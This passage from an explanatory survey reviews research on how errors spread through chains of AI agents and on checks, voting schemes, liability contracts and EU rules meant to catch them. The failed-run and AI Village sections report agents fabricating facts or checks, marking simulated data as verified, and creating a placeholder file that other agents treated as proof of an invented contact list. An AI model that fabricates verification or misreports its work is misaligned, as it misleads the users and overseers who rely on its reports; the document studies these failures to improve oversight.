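If the argument is right, delegation lets through errors that one careful agent would have caught. The evidence so far is mostly about single steps, such as whether an agent doubts a report or whether a summary keeps a warning. But a system with weak steps can still produce better work than one agent, so testing the argument requires comparing their finished results.

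### One agent or several on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version covered 180 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. An April 2026 version covers 260 configurations and six sets of tasks.

One arrangement used a single agent. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directed three subagents and reviewed their results. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let the subagents message one another. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without communicating, and a final step merged their answers. The table shows the average share of tasks that a single agent and an orchestrator with subagents each completed.

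| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis gained most from using several agents, probably because they could study revenue, costs and the market at the same time. All four arrangements with several agents beat the single agent there. Debating agents also did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7 percent) and office work (66.4 percent). In Minecraft, the agents could not divide the work because each step changes which materials are left for the next. Every arrangement with several agents did worse there than a single agent.

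The Minecraft result does not show that errors slipped past a check. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a group had a smaller share and used part of it on messages. This makes the comparison fair in terms of computing power, but in practice people often delegate so that they can use more computing power on a job. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, the agents read more of the files and found more defects. The software and command-line sets also had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

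Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is less decisive. In their strictest test, which allowed for the small number of task sets, a single agent's success rate still predicted how well the other arrangements did, as one would expect. But the tendency for extra agents to help less on tasks a single agent already does well was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The 45 percent rule did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set from the two sets added later, so it may still be a useful rough guide.

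Some jobs need several agents because no single agent has permission to do all the work. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, where no agent could use another department's systems. Many models could do one department's part of a task, but success fell markedly when the work had to pass through several agents. Tasks that cross more departments also tend to have more steps, so the handoffs may not explain the whole drop.

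### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centrally coordinated agents 4.4-fold. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the study (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

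They do not. The study first defines error amplification as a ratio:

error amplification = failure rate of several agents / failure rate of one agent

The single agent failed on 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so even a group that failed every time would have a failure rate only about 1.9 times as high (1 / 0.534). The independent agents failed on 63.0 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate. The orchestrator with subagents failed on 53.7 percent, 1.01 times the single agent's rate.

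The April 2026 version separates this ratio from a "trace-level" measure, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced while working. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level. The study uses one value for each arrangement across all six sets of tasks, so the figures cannot show on which tasks errors spread more easily. Once the analysis controlled for other measures, such as efficiency, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success, though it seemed to matter more on tasks where a single agent did well. The independent agents never read one another's work, so their figure is weak evidence of how errors pass along a chain.

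A more useful result from the same study is that factual errors fell by an average of 22.7 percent, compared with a single agent, in the three arrangements where agents review or challenge one another's work. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4 percent, where numerical answers are easier to verify. When agents did not communicate, errors rose by 4.6 percent. An orchestrator with subagents made about a fifth fewer factual errors than a single agent but four times as many errors in the trace-level figures, so those figures must count something other than factual errors.

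The orchestrator was especially good at preventing omissions, in which agents fail to use facts established earlier. It cut the omission rate to 8.3 percent, from a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 percent. This is evidence against a strong form of Premise 2, because an agent that receives several reports may notice what one of its subagents forgot. But more communication did not always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 12.4 percent in the hybrid arrangement, compared with 1.8 percent under an orchestrator alone.

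The quality of the subagents again seems to matter. On web research, the researchers paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator. A weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than the reverse for all three companies, scoring 21 percent against 19 for OpenAI, 42 against 37 for Anthropic and 23 against 18 for Google. Each result comes from only 100 tasks, so the individual differences could be due to chance, but they agree with Wang and Mannby's finding that a strong orchestrator often fails to make up for a weak reader.

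### One false number, four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces planted errors through a chain of four agents that write reports on companies. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, and a writer turns the analysis into prose. A reviewer then checks that the report is consistent, without access to the filings.

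In one example, a research agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3 percent, and a writer agent attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. A reviewer agent approves the report because its numbers and explanation are consistent. Each agent has done its job properly, but the added calculation and explanation make the false figure look more credible.

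The experiment used 140 questions. Just after the first agent had finished, the researchers inserted 346 false numbers. They then searched each agent's text for these numbers using GPT-4o, an old model that had to rely on its own judgement, and a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text examined | False numbers that GPT-4o detected | False numbers that the program detected |
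| :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Of the false numbers in the final report, 23.7 percent were detected by neither method. Singh and Pawar plausibly argue that errors become harder to detect as agents transform them. A checker can compare a cost figure directly with a filing, but it has to repeat the calculation to check a growth rate.

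Part of the decline probably occurred simply because the writer had left out some of the false numbers. When the researchers ran the chain with another model and no checks, 92.2 percent of the false numbers appeared in the analyst's text but only 65.9 percent in the writer's. A report of 300 to 500 words has to leave out many figures. A checker can't find a number that the writer has dropped, and that number can no longer mislead a reader, although a conclusion based on it might.

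### What an added check achieved

Singh and Pawar then added the program to the chain as a checker. In one version, it checked only the finished report. In another, it checked the text after every handoff and flagged the wrong numbers for the next agent.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check after every handoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| False numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
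| Reports with no false numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks after each handoff cut the share of surviving errors by almost three-quarters. This is strong evidence that a chain does not have to pass on its errors.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". The final check could detect a false number but could not correct it or send the report back, so it could not reduce the number of errors, and the difference between 60.7 and 58.4 percent is probably due to chance. A fairer comparison would also let the final checker have errors corrected.

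The last of the three checks may have flagged more than two-fifths of the errors still in the text. It flagged 10.7 percent of the original 346 false numbers, and only 24.6 percent of them remained by then. The paper also reports that 89.3 percent of errors escaped this check, and treats this as a sign that errors in finished prose are almost impossible to catch, but that percentage includes errors that were no longer in the text.

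Checking early helped a great deal here, but repeating the same check added very little. The three checks were far from independent. The first flagged 75.4 percent of the false numbers, and all three together flagged 76.9 percent, so the second and third caught only about one in sixteen of the errors that the first had missed. Some of the remaining errors had dropped out of the text, but the same program comparing numbers with the same reference values would also tend to miss the same errors each time.

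Access to the right values was essential. Singh and Pawar also asked four other models to find the false numbers in the researcher's original figures without seeing the filings. The weakest detected 51.4 percent and the strongest 87.0 percent. They did better on percentages, where a large error often looked absurd, than on dollar amounts. A false cost of $71.2 billion for Boeing, for example, looks plausible. Outside an experiment, a checker would seldom have a list of correct values, but it could reopen the filing. The planted errors in dollar amounts were fairly large, between 15 and 40 percent, and Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5 percent.

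Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value, but in 87 cases the next agent removed a false number without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps probably explain much of the lower quality rating, because the evaluator judged only whether a report was consistent. A fluent report built on a false figure could therefore score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

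### Repeated edits without a check

Errors can also build up when someone repeatedly delegates work to the same model. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They handed each document repeatedly to the same model rather than to a chain of different agents, but each edit took place in a new session. As in a chain, the model received an earlier session's output and could not consult the original.

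The researchers measured damage with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model first splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file has the same content as the original. Each field has its own program to compare the two files. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 percent of the score and the tips 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

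Each test had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. The table gives the results for the three best of the 19 models, all from early 2026 and since superseded. A large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Tests with at least one large loss |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
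| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

On average, these three models damaged about 25 percent of the content, while the average across all 19 models was about 50 percent. The damage accumulated more slowly than a simple reliability formula would predict. If every pair of edits had preserved 94.3 percent of what it received, as GPT-5.4's first pair did, only about 56 percent would have been intact at the end. This is probably because the damage was uneven, with some documents badly damaged and others hardly changed.

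Large losses accounted for more than 80 percent of the damage by each of these three models, so a checker would prevent most of the harm by catching a few very bad edits. But the study included no checker, so it doesn't show how many errors a second agent would miss. Some would be easy to overlook, because the best models tended to alter content, while weaker ones deleted it. For example, counting the entries in the accounts would reveal a missing expense but not a wrong amount.

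The risk also depends heavily on the material. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98 percent of the content, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. With GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) kept 91.4 percent of their content after 20 edits, compared with 59.9 percent for documents ten times as long. Giving models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent, though a better-designed agent program might have used the tools better.

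These figures will soon be out of date. GPT-4o, from 2024, preserved only 14.7 percent of the content, and GPT-5.4 came out about 16 months later. Newer models probably do less damage, but nothing in the study suggests that errors will stop accumulating. In an extended test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 percent and was still declining.

### Where failed runs went wrong

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen to a mistake, but not which mistakes agents make on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer difficult research questions. A Claude model read the complete record of each run and identified where the fault began, how it spread and whether anything in the record contradicted it. No person repeated the full analysis, but in 59 percent of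 the runs that could be compared, the model placed the fault within one step of the decisive mistake marked by human reviewers.

The faults typically began 18 percent of the way through a run. In 42 percent of runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In another 26 percent, it made something up, such as a fact or a check it never carried out. In 11 percent, it misread or forgot an observation.

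Some errors passed down the chain rather than up. In ten runs, the fault began when a managing agent gave its group a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents never saw the original. In some cases a verifier then approved a correct solution to the wrong problem. The verifier could have caught the error only by comparing the group's task with the user's original request.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

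These figures support the claim that agents can overlook errors they have the means to catch, but they do not show how often this happens. The study looked only at failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out. This selection also helps explain why no response to a detected problem in the sample fully removed the error. Even so, the records show a common way for a correction to fail. An orchestrator noticed that the agents were going in circles and changed the next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

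Wang and colleagues also labelled the same 95 runs using an older classification of 14 failure types, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Each run could receive several labels. Missing or incomplete verification appeared in 44 runs, and incorrect verification also appeared in 44. Together these made up nearly a third of all the labels. The labels describe symptoms, so this does not mean that poor checking caused a third of the failures. Among the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty task description in two.

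Some failures began outside the agents' reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human reviewers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. A count of errors passed between agents would have misclassified many of these runs.

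All the runs were tests in closed environments, and in 92 of them no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. They therefore provide little evidence about errors that lead to a payment or a change in a customer's record, which may be hard to reverse even after someone notices the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have addressed each fault. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74 percent of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67 percent, checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 43 percent, and recording the source of every stored fact in 38 percent. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was already in the plan or the task description, so the agent would have repeated it. These figures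 are judgements based on the records, since nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. An independent judge might also have ignored the evidence, as the original agents did.

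## Ways to restore independent checks, and their costs

Adding another reviewer to a chain helps only if that reviewer can catch what the others missed. In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent had evidence of the error but did not act on it. Telling the agents to check more carefully might have prevented some of those failures. In the heat-pump example, no agent had both of the facts it needed, and the same instruction would not have given any of them the information in the footnote.

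### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Pass the source along with the report | The checker lacks evidence | The checker doesn't read the source, or misreads it in the same way | Two agents read the same material |
| Check in a separate step | The checker has the evidence but doesn't use it | The checking model has the same blind spot | At least one extra call per result |
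| Use a model from another family | The checker has the same weaknesses as the first model | Different models still share some errors and may rely on the same faulty source | A second supplier, and sometimes a weaker checker |
| Decide before seeing other answers | The checker copies | Agents make the same error separately | Agents can't correct one another until later |
| Test against something outside the models | Any of these, for whatever the test covers | The test covers only part of the task | Someone has to write the test, if one is possible |

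Passing the source along uses up the context that delegation would have saved. Quoting only the key passage uses less context, and it prevented most of the errors in Wang and Mannby's small test. Agents can also use a structured handoff, filling in fixed fields instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 study for the Australian government gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes on a plain sentence, the booking agent may assume that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and book business class from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class prompt the booking agent to ask.

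A form protects only the details its designer thought of. A form would have helped with the heat pumps if it had included a field for other building work done in the same year. Two companies can also read the same field differently. In another example from the study, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July.

A separate checking step is useful for agents that have the evidence but tend not to use it, such as Liu and Gao's code auditors. It helps less if a model cannot recognise the error even when asked directly. In that case, a different model is worth trying.

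Adding a different model will not help if every agent trusts the same false record. AI Digest runs AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, would probably have been more useful than another company's model.

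To prevent copying, the Australian study recommends hiding other agents' answers while each agent gives its first response, and varying the order in which they contribute. Agents can still share evidence before giving a verdict, which preserves most of the benefit of discussion when they know different things. The study also recommends shortening or summarising long discussions, because false agreement tends to grow over many rounds. But Liu found that repeated summaries lose evidence, so a developer who follows this advice should keep the full record and let the checker consult it.

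Developers can find out which remedy a chain needs by planting an error in it. If the checker misses the error in normal use but catches it when given the source, the problem is in the handoff. If the checker already had the source and catches the error only when asked a direct question, a separate checking step should help. If it still misses the error, the chain needs a different model or an outside test.

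### Tests outside the models

A compiler, which translates program code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules no matter how many agents have approved it. A proof checker likewise rejects a mathematical proof with an invalid step. Neither depends on what the agents have read or how persuasive a report is, so their failures have little in common with a language model's.

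Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until it can verify each part with an available test.

Even a strict test checks only what someone specified. A program can compile and still calculate the wrong thing. A proof checker confirms that the proof proves the formal statement, but the statement may not mean what the user intended. If the same agent writes both the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both.

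Many tasks have no outside test, at least when the answer is needed. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and designing a compelling logo as an example of work whose success depends on preference. Summaries, advice and forecasts have similar problems. A simple program could confirm that the 30 percent figure appears in the heat-pump evaluation, but not that the reader's reply included everything relevant to this particular school. Splitting the work into smaller parts would produce more facts that a program can check, but an agent or person would still have to judge which facts matter. The school could eventually compare its heating bills, but only after paying for the heat pumps.

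For such tasks, the paper recommends either delegates that have earned high trust or human oversight, which is expensive. Both are scarce, so designers need to decide which results to check.

### Which votes to check

Krishnamaneni's November 2026 study of nine voting agents also analyses this choice. As before, a shared failure occurs in one case in ten, and in the other cases each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. A verifier can replace the majority's decision with its own and is wrong only 2 percent of the time, even during a shared failure, but it cannot check every case.

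An obvious strategy is to check the closest votes, where the agents seem least certain. To see whether this is best, sort the decisions by the size of the majority and calculate for each size

gain from a check = chance that the majority is wrong − chance that the verifier is wrong

Checks should go first to the votes where they bring the largest gain. The following table applies the study's formulas to 10,000 decisions. During a shared failure, each agent is wrong 80 percent of the time in the milder version and 90 percent in the more severe one.

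| Vote | Milder: decisions | Milder: majority wrong | Severe: decisions | Severe: majority wrong |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 to 4 | 826 | 215 (26%) | 751 | 156 (21%) |
| 6 to 3 | 1,789 | 201 (11%) | 1,655 | 69 (4%) |
| 7 to 2 | 3,023 | 305 (10%) | 2,893 | 175 (6%) |
| 8 to 1 | 3,020 | 302 (10%) | 3,105 | 388 (12%) |
| 9 to 0 | 1,342 | 134 (10%) | 1,595 | 387 (24%) |

In the milder version, the closest votes are the best ones to check. Unanimous votes are wrong 10 percent of the time, which is the rate of shared failures. The size of the majority doesn't show whether a shared failure has occurred, because agents that are wrong 80 percent of the time agree with one another exactly as often as agents that are right 80 percent of the time.

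In the severe version, a unanimous vote is a warning sign, because about 24 percent of unanimous decisions are wrong. All nine agents give the wrong answer in 387 of the 1,000 decisions affected by a shared failure, and the right answer in about 1,208 of the other 9,000. That makes 387 wrong decisions out of about 1,595 unanimous ones. Without a shared failure, all nine agents would be wrong together only about once in two million decisions, so shared failures cause nearly all unanimous errors.

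Suppose the budget allows 1,000 checks.

| How the 1,000 checks are used | Wrong majorities checked, milder version | Wrong majorities checked, severe version |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Closest votes first | 234 | 167 |
| Random votes | 116 | 118 |
| Unanimous votes only | 100 | 243 |

The verifier would be wrong in about 20 of the 1,000 cases under any of these plans. Checking the closest votes is the best plan in the milder version. In the severe version, it still beats checking at random, but checking unanimous votes is better than both.

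With more checks available, checking the closest votes first can be worse than checking at random. In the severe version, the next closest votes after the 5-to-4 votes are the 6-to-3 votes, which are wrong only 4 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the average decision. Beyond about 1,650 checks, random checking leaves fewer decisions wrong. At about 2,400 checks, Krishnamaneni reports that checking the closest votes first leaves 9.98 percent of decisions wrong, while random checking leaves 9.41 percent. Checking in order of expected gain, starting with the unanimous votes and then the 5-to-4 votes, leaves only 6.73 percent wrong.

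An organisation may not know which version it faces. Krishnamaneni recommends sampling decisions with majorities of every size, comparing them with trusted answers, and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. An organisation that checks only disagreements would collect no evidence on whether its unanimous decisions are reliable. The percentages are illustrations, because the model assumes that every check costs the same and that all nine agents are equally skilled, and it involved no real agents.

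The orchestrator can use this method only if it knows how close each vote was. Suppose the nine agents work in three teams, and each team leader reports only its team's majority. If two teams vote yes by 2 to 1 and the third votes no by 3 to 0, the orchestrator sees two teams in favour and one against, although only four of the nine agents voted yes. The leaders can report the number of yes votes instead, which gives the orchestrator the correct total without any extra messages. Sending every vote to every agent takes 72 messages instead of 12 and makes the majority no more accurate.

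The verifier must also be independent of the shared failure. If it always fails at the same time as the agents, the best cutoff Krishnamaneni tested, checking only the 5-to-4 votes, reduces wrong decisions only from 11.57 percent to 10.39 percent in the milder version.

### Signed reports and liability

Checks are harder to organise when the agents belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose recursive verification for this situation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B verifies C's work and obtains a signed statement from C. B then sends A its own work with the signed statements. A verifies B's work directly and examines the signatures to confirm that B has verified C's. Longer chains repeat this procedure at each level.

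Liability follows the same path. If a mistake by B's subcontractor C harms A, B is still liable to A under their contract, but can seek compensation from C. To make this enforceable, a delegate pays a deposit before starting and can lose it if the work is bad.

The signatures still don't show whether B checked C's work well. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that signing an activity log commits the signer to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the logged actions happened.

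A zero-knowledge proof can establish more than a signature does. It lets a delegate show that it ran an agreed program on certain data without revealing the data. In principle, this could prove that the document reader had processed the whole heat-pump evaluation, including page 61. It would not have exposed the missing footnote, because the reader did process that page and then left the footnote out of its reply.

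Another of the paper's options is to have several agents judge a result and reward those who give the majority answer. This discourages a lone agent from lying or guessing. But when most agents share a mistake, an agent that notices it earns more by repeating it than by correcting it.

Liability may do more than signatures to encourage good checks, because it gives B a reason to find C's errors. Suppose C is wrong once in 100 results, each error costs A $1,000, and a $1 check by B catches 90 percent of the errors. Each check prevents an average loss of

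0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $9

If B has to pay for every error, checking is worthwhile. But if A discovers only one error in ten, a check saves B an average of 90 cents, which is less than the check costs. The same is true if A discovers every error but can recover at most $100 for each.

Under the proposed contracts, a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts up a deposit of its own. This keeps costs low when most work is good. But it relies on the delegator noticing errors, and the delegator handed off the work partly to avoid examining the evidence. An error found after the deadline can still damage the delegate's reputation, but this helps only if the delegate expects to need that reputation.

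For long chains, the paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority. Users would then not have to trace a loss through several companies they had never heard of. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

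An AI agent has no money to lose, so in practice its operator would have to accept the liability. The operator then has a reason to make the agent check more carefully, or to buy insurance and leave the checks as they are. Stopping to ask a person restores an independent check only if the person sees relevant evidence. The school manager would probably have approved a report that heat pumps save 30 percent, but a question about whether the school planned to insulate its roof might have exposed the mistake.

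Tomašev and colleagues note that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. They also warn against placing people in a chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they cannot control. They suggest interrupting people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, which requires agents to recognise when they are uncertain.

### Competing by skipping checks

An agent's operator can save time and money by leaving out checks that customers can't see. Suppose one document-reading service charges $10 and gives one wrong answer in 100. Another charges $11, checks its answers, and gives one wrong answer in 1,000. If a wrong answer costs the customer $1,000, the cheaper service costs an average of $20 per job including errors ($10 plus 0.01 × $1,000), and the other costs $12. A buyer who sees only the prices will choose the cheaper service, and the service that checks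 its answers may have to stop checking them to stay in business.

Tomašev and colleagues expect competition of this kind in markets where agents hire one another. They propose "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. Other tasks could have different levels of service, with cheap delegation for routine work and more thorough checks for critical work. They also want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, because otherwise people who can afford only the cheapest service would face most of the risk.

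Requiring checks only for certain tasks makes economic sense. If a wrong answer cost only $50 in the example above, requiring the check would make customers slightly worse off, because the checked service would cost an average of $11.05 and the unchecked one $10.50.

A rule requiring checks would work better if it also required them to catch a certain share of planted errors. Otherwise, an operator could easily comply by using a cheap model that approves almost everything. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers this way, by mixing known bad results into their normal work. The same test could apply to B's checks on C, although an operator might tune its agent to catch planted errors and miss others.

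Current technical standards give buyers little help. Tomašev and colleagues found that Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, accepted a task marked as complete without further verification and had no standard place for a proof. They suggest adding a field where the delegator states in advance what evidence it requires, such as a signed test log. A delegate that could not provide the evidence would have to decline the job. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no trial of the deposits, firebreaks or safety floors.

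### Controls within and between organisations

Reid and colleagues organise their recommendations by who can carry them out. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can compare the final result with the user's original request, in addition to checking each agent's part. It can also label which shared files someone has verified, look for implausible results at each handoff, and save earlier states to restore after an error.

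The study also advises organisations to ask whether they need an agent at all. A fixed sequence of steps is less flexible but gives errors fewer ways to spread. If people review the agents' work, the organisation should limit how much each reviewer handles and slow the agents down when the reviewers fall behind. Both measures lose some of the speed that makes delegation attractive.

Organisations whose agents work together under shared rules can agree on what important terms mean, keep records that can be combined, and test their agents jointly. None of them can do this alone, because each usually sees only its own agents and logs. On the open internet there may be no shared rules, so the study recommends treating every unfamiliar agent as untrusted. This is safer, but it repeats work that a reliable agent has already done.

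Several of the study's open problems affect independent checks. There is no established method for testing a whole system of agents. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with each added agent, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so a convincing test needs many expensive runs. Organisations rarely publish the failures they find internally, so it is hard to learn how often errors pass through chains in ordinary use.

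Another open problem is how to tell whether agents are independent of each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If one owner controls a hundred agents that all endorse a supplier, their endorsements may amount to one opinion. According to the study, technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

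The study covers many risks besides unchecked errors and gives few measurements of how well its recommended controls work. It is more useful as a list of controls to test than as evidence that a particular combination of them is enough.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Under Article 14, on human oversight, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' abilities and limits, and to keep in mind that they may come to trust the systems' output automatically or too much (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

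These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will apply from August 2028 to AI in products covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

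Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own. The crews that Skitka taught about the bias still followed many of the wrong recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer can undo the effect of a well-designed warning by giving a reviewer too many cases to read.

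Article 14 has a stronger rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that it is not enough for one person to confirm the match and another to countersign. The law allows exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two checks may still not be fully independent, because both people know the system has reported a match. They are more likely to catch its mistakes if they compare the original images before seeing the system's confidence in the match.

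Article 14's duties concern the people who oversee a high-risk system, not one AI system's over-reliance on another. It does not require an orchestrator to examine a subagent's evidence or a second model to be independent of the first. The Act's separate requirements on accuracy and risk management may still lead a provider to test checks between AI systems. But a provider could meet the awareness requirement even if copies of one model did all the checking before the result reached a person.
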